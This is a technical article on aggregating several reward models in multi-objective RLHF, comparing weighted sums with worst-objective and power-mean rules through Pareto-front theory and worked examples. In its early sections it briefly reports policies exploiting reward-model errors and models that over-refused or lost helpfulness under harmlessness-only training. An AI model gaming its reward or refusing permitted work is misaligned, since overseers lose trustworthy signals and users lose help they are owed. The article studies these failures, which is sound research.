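# Worst-objective and p-norm reward aggregation compared with weighted sums in multi-objective alignment

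## Combining several rewards into one training objective

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model to do well on several standards at once. The standards may be qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or the preferences of groups of people who want different things. Each standard has its own numerical score, called a reward. Training algorithms maximize a single number, so developers need a formula to combine the rewards. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. Other formulas give more weight to whichever reward is lowest, and the most extreme counts only that reward. Many of these belong to a family that mathematicians call power means and alignment papers call "p-norm aggregation". The choice of formula matters most when the standards conflict, because it then determines which of them the model meets less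 well.

### From human comparisons to a trained model

The rewards usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to answer questions instead of continuing text. They then collect people's judgments about which responses are better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

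OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine responses give 36 of them). The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). Training fits these numbers to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

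P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The zero point of a reward is therefore arbitrary. OpenAI's team set it by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The zero point is a technicality with one reward, but it matters when a formula compares the levels of different rewards.

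In the last step the language model figures as a policy, written π: a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was before this training step. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀ but leaves it less freedom to increase the reward.

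The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by splitting their comparison data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting its errors. It is less clear how much the KL penalty helps. The same team set its strength at only 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it. The penalised objective is still standard, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also starts from it, although many recent pipelines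 judge a response against others sampled for the same prompt and no longer train a separate network to estimate the expected reward.

### Why one reward is often not enough

Bai and colleagues collected two kinds of comparison. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. If the two standards were unrelated, it would have scored near chance, so they must often rank responses in opposite orders. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example from its annotation scheme, in which annotators ranked the same two responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. When the question was how to become a serial killer, the more complete and better organised answer ranked higher for helpfulness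 and lower for harmlessness.

Training on one standard alone can make a model worse by others. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained only on a harmlessness reward got the highest harmlessness score, but its helpfulness dropped sharply. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem when many of their early policies told users to seek professional help at any sign of displeasure.

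Balancing several objectives doesn't necessarily require several reward models. Bai and colleagues found that a single one, trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, learned to favour helpful answers where appropriate and polite refusals elsewhere, and that larger models depended less on the exact mixture. OpenAI's team used one reward for InstructGPT, prioritising helpfulness in training and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. But a single reward only moves the trade-off into the data mixture or the instructions to annotators, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) objects that it stays implicit there. Separate rewards make it explicit. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because a single model can struggle to do well on both. Some applications have more than two objectives. Paunova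 (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that must be helpful, harmless, honest, concise and true to the company's tone.

### Several qualities, or several groups

People can disagree, just as standards can conflict. OpenAI's labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Much of the disagreement may be noise. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on, so there was little systematic division within the team. However, a screened team of about 40 contractors is a poor sample of the public. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) addresses the case where groups do differ systematically, so that each has its own reward but one model has to serve them all.

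The mathematics is the same whether the rewards represent qualities or groups, because a formula that combines qualities and a "welfare function" that combines people's rewards both take a list of numbers and return one number. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) move from qualities to people by assigning an objective to each stakeholder. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) use both kinds of combination, letting each group put its own weights on the same qualities and then combining the groups.

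Trading off objectives for a single user differs ethically from trading off rewards between groups. Going to the dentist is sensible because the person who endures the drilling also keeps the tooth. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) uses this example to introduce John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Similarly, a user who gets a blunter but more accurate answer loses on tone and gains on accuracy. When one group's reward falls so that another's can rise, the first group gets nothing in return.

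Chappell and Meissner, who defend utilitarianism, answer that the people who benefit are separate persons too, and that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts uncompensated costs. They add that caring only about the worst-off person has absurd results, such as giving that person a lollipop rather than averting a pandemic that would harm only other people. Prioritarianism offers a compromise by giving extra weight to the worse off without ignoring everyone else, but according to *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012), it fails to respect the distinction between persons in much the same way as utilitarianism does. These arguments don't tell a trainer which formula to use. An argument for protecting the lowest-scoring *group* also may not carry over to the lowest-scoring *quality*, which needs its own justification, such as that a response is useless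 if it fails badly on any one count.

Trade-offs between qualities can also be trade-offs between people. The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is partly of this kind. If someone asks for help with a bank robbery, complying would help the robber and harm the people in the bank.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates what a model should do with disagreement from whose judgments define success. A rule for combining rewards addresses only the first question. The second must be decided beforehand, and a group whose reward is left out has no influence under any rule, however egalitarian.

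### Reward vectors, dominance and the weighted sum

With K rewards, the reward vector of a response y to a prompt x is its list of scores, (r₁(x, y), …, r_K(x, y)). A policy's reward vector is the average of these vectors over prompts and the policy's responses. The attainable set contains the reward vectors of all allowed policies, which may be every possible policy or only those within some KL distance of the reference model.

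A single reward ranks any two policies. Several rewards generally do not, since one policy may lead on the first reward and trail on the second. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the standard definitions for such cases:

- One alternative *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one.
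- An alternative is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative dominates it. The Pareto-optimal alternatives together form the Pareto front.

An alternative is *weakly Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative is strictly better on every objective. Every Pareto-optimal alternative is also weakly Pareto-optimal, but so are some alternatives where one reward could increase without lowering any other.

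Dominance discards bad options and then goes silent, and something else has to choose among the rest. The weighted sum does so by maximising

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. A weight of zero means that the objective doesn't count at all. The weights act as fixed exchange rates: with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, one point on the first reward is worth three on the second, whether the second stands at 9 or at 1. Non-linear formulas give up exactly this constancy.

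The weighted sum is popular largely because it is itself an ordinary reward, so the RLHF pipeline runs on it unchanged. The KL penalty needs no special treatment either. Xiong and Singh subtract it from every entry of the policy's reward vector, and since the weights add up to 1, this is the same as subtracting it once from the total. They report that nearly all earlier work on multi-objective RLHF combines rewards with a weighted sum. Choosing the weights is harder than it looks, though. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the weight on an objective need not double what the policy achieves on it, so an engineer who sets weights in advance is guessing at the outcome.

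### Four responses

In a small example, a model can give one of three responses to a prompt, and sometimes a fourth. Two rewards score these responses as follows.

| Response | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 9 |
| D (sometimes available) | 6 | 6 |

If the rewards are helpfulness and harmlessness, A might be a full answer to a risky question, B a vague half-answer and C a flat refusal. D would be a cleverer reply, such as one that explains what is wrong with the request and helps with its legitimate part. If the rewards belong to two groups, one group likes A very much and the other likes C very much, while neither is enthusiastic about B.

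Without D, the responses A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, because none dominates another. A scores higher than B on the first reward (9 against 4) and lower on the second (1 against 4). C scores lower than B on the first and higher on the second, by the same margins. A and C each score higher than the other on one reward. With D included, B is no longer Pareto-optimal, because D scores higher on both rewards. A and C remain Pareto-optimal, because each has the single highest score on one reward. If the model could give a response scoring (4, 7) instead of D, that response would dominate B, but B would still be weakly Pareto-optimal, because no available response would beat it on both rewards.

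All this assumes that the model must always give the same response. A policy that gave A half the time and C the other half would average (5, 5), which is higher than B on both rewards, although no user would receive a (5, 5) response. Whether this should count against B depends on whether the trainer cares about average rewards or the rewards of each response.

The choice among A, B and C depends on what the rewards represent. A and C each total 10 points, and B totals 8. If the rewards measure qualities and users care mostly about the first, A is the better product. If the rewards belong to two groups, the case for B is that neither group is left with a score of 1. In moving from A to B, the favoured group loses five points and the other gains three, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is an improvement. They can also doubt that the points are comparable, since *A Roadmap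 to Pluralistic Alignment* cautions that the values different people report may not lie on the same scale.

Comparing formulas therefore involves two questions. The first is reach, meaning which Pareto-optimal policies a formula can produce as its weights and other settings vary. The second is selection, meaning which policy it produces once the settings are fixed, and whether the trainer had reason to want that policy. Without D, the formulas differ in reach, because no choice of weights gives B a higher weighted sum than both A and C, while maximizing the lowest score selects B. With D, the difference is in selection. Equal weights and the lowest-score rule both select D, but weights of 0.7 and 0.3 select A (6.6 against 6 for D). Evidence on one question doesn't settle the other, since a model that becomes more balanced after training on a non-linear formula may have reached a policy that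 some weighted sum would also have found.

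## Which Pareto-optimal policies a weighted sum can reach

A short calculation shows why no weighted sum selects B when A, B and C are the only responses. Let w be the weight on the first reward and 1 − w the weight on the second. The weighted sums are:

- A: 9w + (1 − w) = 1 + 8w
- B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- C: w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w

The weighted sums for A and C add up to 10 for every w, so the larger is always at least 5 and no choice of weights selects B. Rules that give priority to raising the lowest score do select B, which is a common argument for them. But the argument holds only if the model must settle on one response, and language models normally sample from several.

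### Supported and unsupported points

On a plot with the first reward on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, all reward vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope −w/(1 − w). Higher sums correspond to parallel lines further out, so the attainable point with the highest weighted sum is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. Changing the weights changes the slope. A *supported point* is a Pareto-optimal point that maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. B is unsupported because it lies below the line through A and C, on which the two scores total 10, and for any such weights at least one of A and C has a higher weighted sum than B.

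A balanced response scoring (b, b) beats A and C when w lies between (9 − b)/8 and (b − 1)/8. If b is below 5, there is no such w. At 5.1 the range is only about 0.49 to 0.51, so a compromise that barely beats the average of the extremes is supported, but the trainer has to get the weights almost exactly right to find it. The range widens to 0.375 to 0.625 for response D, which scores (6, 6), and would be 0.25 to 0.75 for a response scoring (7, 7). Support also depends on the scores of the alternatives. If C scored (1, 5) instead of (1, 9), B would win for every w between 0.25 and 0.375.

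A weighted sum's failure to ever select a compromise isn't always a defect. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. If the company sells everything at market prices, a weighted sum with those prices as weights equals its revenue, and it has no reason to choose the mixed site. If the owner prefers the mixed site anyway, perhaps because it partly satisfies two kinds of client, their preferences aren't linear and a weighted sum misrepresents them.

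A weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal policies, but with strictly positive weights it never selects a dominated policy, because any policy that dominated its choice would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, it can. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example with two actions that score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). If the second reward has zero weight, the actions tie, and training may select the worse one.

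These facts long predate language models. Arthur Geoffrion's 1968 paper on "proper efficiency" is a classical source for the result that, if the objectives are concave and the options form a convex set, positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal point at which the exchange rate between the objectives stays bounded. In 1997 Indraneel Das and John Dennis described two drawbacks of sweeping through many weights to map out a Pareto front. The sweep misses any point in a dent in the front, such as B, and evenly spaced weights generally produce unevenly spaced points, even on a front without dents.

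### What changes when the model can randomise

The even mix of A and C averages (5, 5), so it dominates B. Its weighted sum is 5 for every w, the same number that ruled out B. The match is no coincidence, because von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, for a finite set of responses, a response maximises no weighted sum exactly when some random mix of responses beats it on every reward. An unsupported response is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal if the policy may mix responses and only average rewards count.

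A trainer who has two policies can make a third by tossing a biased coin to decide which of them answers. The third policy's average reward vector lies on the line segment between theirs, and the trainer can reach every point on that segment by varying the bias. The set of achievable average reward vectors therefore contains the segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex and has no dents.

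If the attainable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point is supported, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum with non-negative weights. With two rewards, the vectors that beat such a point on both rewards form a quadrant with its corner at that point. The quadrant doesn't overlap the attainable set, and both are convex, so a straight line can separate them. This line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant, so it corresponds to non-negative weights. The point maximises the weighted sum with those weights. With three or more rewards, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

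Roijers and colleagues conclude that points like B matter in only one of the settings they consider, where preferences may be non-linear and policies must be deterministic. In their other settings, policies that maximise weighted sums, together with mixes of them, are enough. Lu and colleagues proved in 2022 that the attainable set is convex for stochastic policies in reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and actions, it is also a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. They also prove that a stochastic policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights, and weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises one in which some weights may be zero. With deterministic policies, maximising a sum with positive weights still yields only Pareto-optimal policies but may miss some of them.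 Their example of this is a one-step choice among several actions, like the choice among A, B and C.

An agent can also mix outcomes without randomizing. Roijers and colleagues discuss an example adapted from White (1982), in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives more of both rewards than always choosing (1, 1), as long as the agent doesn't discount the future too heavily. A language model can do something similar by giving answers like A to some prompts and answers like C to others. When the reward is an average over thousands of similar prompts, even a deterministic model can come close to any mix. All of this applies only to average rewards.

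### Why the KL penalty does not reopen the gap

RLHF also subtracts a KL penalty, which is convex in the policy rather than linear, so the argument needs another step. Convexity means that the KL divergence of a mix is at most the average of the divergences of the policies in it. Suppose the reference model gives A half the time and C half the time. A policy that always gives A, or always gives C, has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, while the even mix has a divergence of zero because it is the reference model. With β = 1, subtracting the penalty from both rewards leaves (8.31, 0.31) for always A, (0.31, 8.31) for always C and (5, 5) for the mix. The mix does better than the average of the other two policies, which is (4.31, 4.31).

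Mixing two policies never does worse than the straight line between them, so the penalty can only make the front bulge outwards, and every Pareto-optimal point stays supported. A hard limit on the KL divergence doesn't change this, because any mix of two policies within the limit is also within it.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, apply this reasoning to language models. Panacea is a single model that takes the weights as an input and adjusts its behaviour to them, so one training run can serve users with different priorities. They prove that it covers the entire Pareto front if it can maximise the combined objective for every choice of weights and can represent every probability distribution over responses. In the proof, they treat the penalised reward of a mix as exactly the average of the parts. It is actually at least the average, but the conclusion still holds.

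Zhong and colleagues call both conditions easy to satisfy. That is plausible for a large model whose parameters can all change, but less obvious for Panacea, where training changes only a small set of added parameters (a low-rank adapter) and the user's weights enter each weight matrix as one number per reward.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, obtain a stronger result for problems with a KL penalty. If the policy is unrestricted and explores sufficiently, each choice of weights has exactly one best policy, and sweeping through the weights covers the whole front. For a single prompt that policy has a simple form:

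π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp[(w r₁(y) + (1 − w) r₂(y)) / β].

If the reference model gives A, B and C with equal probability and β = 1, equal weights lead to a policy that gives A and C about 42% of the time each and B about 16%. Its average on each reward is about 4.8 before the penalty. This balanced policy does better than B on both rewards, even though the weighted sum could never have selected B itself.

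### Where the gap survives

The convexity argument fails when mixing is impossible or unacceptable. For example, some systems sample several candidate responses and return the single one with the highest weighted sum. If A and C are both among the candidates, such a system never returns B. If C is missing, B beats A whenever w is below 0.375, so the user gets the compromise only because the sample didn't include one of the extremes.

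Randomised policies are also unsuitable for some applications. Roijers and colleagues suggest that a doctor perhaps shouldn't choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners. A language model that handles benefit claims might face a similar objection, because two people who submit the same claim expect the same answer.

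The set of models that training can produce may also be too narrow. Suppose a model has a single adjustable parameter. It always gives A at one end of the parameter's range, B in the middle, and C at the other end. In between, it mixes B with either A or C, but no setting mixes A with C. Within this family B is Pareto-optimal even on average, and no weighted sum selects it. A large language model has much more freedom. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can begin with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" half the time and continue consistently from either. But a model trained with a small adapter or for a short time may not learn to do this.

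A related problem arises with rewarded soups, a method that trains one model for each reward and then averages the models' parameters. The merged model isn't guaranteed to do as well as choosing at random between the original models' responses. If its rewards fall below the line between those of its two parent models, sending each request to one parent at random would give better average rewards. When Zhong and colleagues merged models for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, most of the merged models clustered in one corner of the front. Jiang and colleagues compared merged models with models trained separately at evenly spaced weights, using hypervolume, which measures how much of the reward space a set of models dominates. The merged models scored 0.75 and the separately trained ones 3.76.

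### Do trained language models meet the gap?

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (2026) studies models that, like Panacea, take preference weights as input and trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. It reports two ways in which such models fail to offer the full range of compromises. The first, which it calls the Geometric Gap, is that the weighted sum can't reach policies that lie in dents in the Pareto front. The second, the Optimization Gap, is that the rewards pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions during training, and the model's behaviour becomes fragmented as the preferences vary. Fixing only one of these problems wasn't enough in the setting studied.

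The convexity results imply that a dent in the front of average rewards requires a restriction on the policies, such as a model too small or too rigid to represent a mixture of policies. Poor optimisation can also leave a gap in the plotted front, and the plot doesn't show which is the cause. A simple test would be to take the trained models on either side of the gap and send each prompt to one of them at random. If this mixture does as well as the model trained with a non-linear rule, the rule wasn't needed to reach that trade-off.

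Other results give little sign of dents. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhong and colleagues found smooth fronts that bulge outwards, as the theory predicts. This is limited evidence, because they trained most of these models on weighted sums. A weighted sum reaches only supported points, so its results would form such a front even if it had missed good policies in a dent. They ran a more informative test using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It compared the weighted sum with the shortfall rule, which minimises the largest weighted gap between a reward and its best achievable value and can reach points in dents. The weighted sum had a slightly higher hypervolume with both base models (0.322 against 0.317, and 0.337 against 0.334). If the front had a deep dent, the shortfall rule should have scored higher.

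Experiments by Zhong and colleagues also show that poor optimisation can easily look like a limit on which policies a weighted sum can reach. They trained eleven separate models, one for each of eleven weightings, which researchers usually regard as the best achievable result. Panacea, a single model, still found a better front. If each of the eleven models had maximised its own weighted sum, Panacea could not have beaten them on those sums, so training had most likely not found the best policies.

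The gap could easily have appeared in *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026). The paper used an evolutionary search to improve an agent's "harness", the prompts, tools and control code around a language model, rather than training a model, and selected a single harness at the end. On a secure programming benchmark with 30 tasks, a search guided by the shortfall rule produced code that was both working and secure on 76.7% of tasks, compared with 70.0% for a search guided by a weighted sum, a difference of two tasks.

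The shortfall rule's harness scored 76.7% on functionality and 93.3% on security, while the weighted sum's harness scored 70.0% and 73.3%. Because the shortfall rule's harness was better on both, it also had a higher weighted sum for any choice of weights. A weighted sum could therefore have selected it, but the weighted-sum search never found it. Yu and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They say that whether a front has dents is an empirical question, and that on their benchmarks better harnesses often improved functionality and security together. In their view, the shortfall rule helped mainly by keeping pressure on whichever objective was further behind.

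There is therefore little evidence that weighted sums miss good policies in language-model training. That evidence comes mostly from work on helpfulness and harmlessness, though, and the Pareto front could look different with many groups or small models.

### Flat stretches, corners and uneven steps

Even on a front without dents, a weighted sum can be a poor way to choose a policy. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a policy can mix actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), so the front is a straight line between those points. With equal weights every mix ties, and with any other weights one of the extremes is best. The same happens with A, B and C. At w = 0.5 every mix of A and C has a weighted sum of 5, and at w = 0.51 the best policy is always to give A. The balanced mix is supported, but no weights make it the unique best policy. Qiu and colleagues prefer the shortfall rule partly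 because each point on the line is the unique best choice for some setting of that rule's weights.

A KL penalty breaks these ties, but how much control it gives the trainer depends on its strength. If the reference model gives A and C equally often, the odds of A against C under the best policy are exp[(16w − 8)/β]. At w = 0.51, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 when β = 1 and about 5 to 1 when β = 0.1. When β = 0.001, the value that Bai and colleagues used, moving w from 0.5 to just 0.5001 raises the odds to about 5 to 1. Their rewards were on a different scale, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But with a weak penalty, a policy can be the unique optimum for some w and still be nearly impossible to reach by adjusting w.

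Jiang and colleagues work out how fast the outcome moves in general. For a single prompt, the speed at which the pair of penalised rewards changes as w changes is

(1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂),

where the variance is taken over the responses the current policy gives. The square root only ranges from about 0.71 to 1, so the variance does most of the work. While a model still switches between responses that favour different rewards, a small change in the weights has a large effect. Once it has settled on one type of response, even a large change does little. This explains why evenly spaced weights produce unevenly spaced policies, as Das and Dennis had observed.

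Jiang and colleagues measured the unevenness by dividing the largest gap between neighbouring policies by the smallest. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem with a trade-off between treasure value and travel time, evenly spaced weights gave a ratio of about 17. Their method, which estimates the shape of the front and adjusts the weights to suit it, reduced this to 1.45. They also trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual accuracy. The ratio fell from 5.89 to 2.93, but the improvement is uncertain because the lower figure had a standard deviation of 5.35.

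Uneven steps matter when engineers tune weights by hand, which they usually do by trying some weights, looking at the resulting behaviour and adjusting. Hayes and colleagues call this "semi-blind", because the engineers examine only a few possible policies and may stop at one that is acceptable but far from the best. Training a set of policies first and letting people choose among them avoids some of the guesswork. Roijers and colleagues point out that people find it easier to compare real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. But if the set comes from evenly spaced weights, it may contain several nearly identical policies and none from the part of the front that people would have chosen.

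Corners cause a different problem. When D is available and there is no KL penalty, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 select A because they lie outside the range that selects D. A trainer who chose these weights because the first reward seemed somewhat more important ends up with a score of only 1 on the second. The trainer meant the weights to express importance, but the sum uses them as exchange rates. Moving from D to A gains three points on the first reward, which count for 2.1, and loses five on the second, which count for 1.5. A trainer who saw D and A side by side might well have chosen D.

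### The case for constant exchange rates

The convexity result is the basis of an argument for constant exchange rates, known on the forum LessWrong as the "fungibility theorem". Suppose a model gives up three points of harmlessness to gain one point of helpfulness on medical questions, but won't give up one point of harmlessness for the same gain on legal questions, which are equally common. Reversing both decisions would leave overall helpfulness unchanged, since the model would lose a point on medical questions and gain one on legal questions. Harmlessness would rise, since the model would gain three points on medical questions and lose only one on legal questions. The original policy therefore wasn't Pareto-optimal. To avoid such waste, a policy has to trade its rewards at the same rate everywhere, which is what maximising a weighted sum does.

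This argument is correct for average rewards, but it doesn't determine what the exchange rate should be or require the trainer to fix the rate before knowing which policies are attainable. A trainer could look for the Pareto-optimal policy with the highest worst average reward. That policy also implies a constant exchange rate, but the rate results from the search instead of being chosen beforehand. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who cares about the balance within each response, because a gain on one question then doesn't make up for a loss on another.

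Xiong and Singh write that linear aggregation "rules out" policies that favour particular objectives, such as the worst one. This is mistaken about which policies a weighted sum can reach in the setting they study, where they combine average rewards, use stochastic policies and apply a KL penalty. Unless the model family is too restricted, the policy with the highest worst reward maximises some weighted sum, and a trainer who knew the right weights could find it by maximising that sum.

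The claim is right about weights chosen in advance. Suppose again that C scores (1, 5) and D is unavailable. Equal weights select A, whose weighted sum is 5 against 4 for B, even though A's second reward is only 1 and B scores 4 on both. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would have selected B. But those weights imply that the trainer cared more than twice as much about the second reward, when the trainer may only have wanted neither reward to be low.

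## Weighted power means and the meaning of p

A trainer who wants neither reward to be low can build that wish into the formula, instead of hunting for weights that happen to produce it. The usual tool is the weighted power mean. For positive rewards r₁, …, r_K it is

M_p = (w₁r₁^p + w₂r₂^p + … + w_K r_K^p)^(1/p),

with positive weights that add up to 1. The formula raises each reward to the power p, takes a weighted average and then undoes the power. If every reward equals 4, the result is 4 for any p. Xiong and Singh call this "p-norm aggregation", although for p below 1 it isn't a norm in the mathematical sense. True norms, with p of at least 1, appear in rules that measure how far each reward falls short of its best value.

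At p = 1 the formula is the weighted sum. At p = 0 it is undefined because the exponent 1/p requires dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the weighted geometric mean, r₁^w₁ · r₂^w₂ · … · r_K^w_K. Economists call this Nash welfare when the rewards belong to people. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. As p falls further, the result depends more and more on the lowest reward. At p = −10, a reward of 1 raised to the power p is still 1, while a reward of 9 becomes about 0.0000000003. As p approaches minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest reward, whatever the weights.

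The comparison below weights the two objectives equally. Response A scores (9, 1) and response B scores (4, 4). Response C, which scores (1, 9), has the same power means as A.

| p | Kind of mean | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | Square of the average square root | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | Geometric | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.8 | 4 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 4 |

The power mean of unequal rewards always falls as p falls, a standard property listed in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021). A's score therefore crosses B's only once, at p = 0.5, and B scores higher exactly when p is below 0.5.

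At p = 0, A's score of 3 means that its rewards of 9 and 1 are as good as rewards of 3 and 3. This reading goes back to Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on income inequality. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (2019) explains that Atkinson compared mean income with the "equally distributed equivalent" income, the amount that would produce the same welfare if everyone received it. His measure of inequality is the gap between the two as a share of mean income. For A, the gap is 20% at p = 0.5, 40% at p = 0 and 64% at p = −1. A trainer who chooses p = 0 would give up as much as 40% of A's average reward to make the two rewards equal. The World Bank's *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls the exponent the inequality aversion parameter, with lower values meaning stronger aversion.

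Balance is an advantage only when p is below 1. Moving one point from A's higher reward to its lower one gives (8, 2). This raises the power mean from 3 to 4 at p = 0 and changes nothing at p = 1. At p = 2 it lowers the power mean from about 6.4 to 5.8, so lopsided responses score higher. The power mean is concave for p up to 1, so the power mean of the average of two reward vectors is at least the average of their power means. Above 1 it is convex and the inequality reverses. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) therefore uses p below 1 for benefits and p above 1 for losses, where the aim is a low total and the largest loss should count most.

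### Which unsupported points a given p can reach

Raising rewards to a power before adding them changes the shape of the Pareto front. At p = 0.5, the rule adds square roots, which turn A, B and C into (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), three points on a straight line. At p = 0, the rule adds logarithms, and the points become (2.20, 0), (1.39, 1.39) and (0, 2.20). B now lies beyond the line between A and C, so the rule selects B whenever the weight on the first reward is between about 0.37 and 0.63. At p = −1, the range of weights that select B widens to between 0.16 and 0.84.

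Reaching points in deeper dents of the Pareto front requires a lower p. Suppose the only compromise scores (2, 2) instead of (4, 4). It is still Pareto-optimal, but at p = 0 it loses for every choice of weights. Its geometric mean is 2, while the geometric means of A and C always multiply to 9, so at least one of them is 3 or more. At p = −1 with equal weights, the compromise wins, 2 to 1.8. Any fixed, finite p reaches some unsupported points and misses others, so whether power means overcome the limits of weighted sums depends on p.

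For a finite list of responses with positive rewards, a weighted power mean with some finite p can select any Pareto-optimal response. The trainer can make each weight proportional to the target's reward raised to the power −p, so that the mean compares responses by their ratios to the target. Any response with different scores is below the target on at least one reward, and a sufficiently negative p makes that shortfall outweigh any gains on the others. But the resulting weights can be hard to read as statements of importance. For a target scoring (8, 2) at p = −5, the first weight is 1,024 times the second.

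All of this applies to choosing a single response. If only average rewards count, the even mix of A and C beats B at every p.

### Implicit weights

Except at p = 1, the exchange rate between two rewards depends on their current levels. To find it, start from M^p = w₁r₁^p + … + w_K r_K^p and differentiate both sides with respect to r_i. This gives p · M^(p−1) · ∂M/∂r_i = p · w_i · r_i^(p−1), and therefore

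∂M/∂r_i = w_i · (M/r_i)^(1−p).

The same expression holds at p = 0. These derivatives are the implicit weights that the formula gives to small changes in each reward. A reward below M counts for more than its stated weight, and a reward above M counts for less. If all rewards are equal, the implicit weights equal the stated ones, so the stated weights are the exchange rates between rewards in that case.

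At A, with equal stated weights, the implicit weights at p = 0.5 are 1/3 for the higher reward and 1 for the lower, so the lower reward counts 3 times as much. At p = 0, the geometric mean, each implicit weight is inversely proportional to its reward, and the lower reward counts 9 times as much. At p = −1, the implicit weights are 0.02 and 1.62, and the lower reward counts 81 times as much. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same effect for people, where the geometric mean reduces the influence of users whose values are much higher than those of others.

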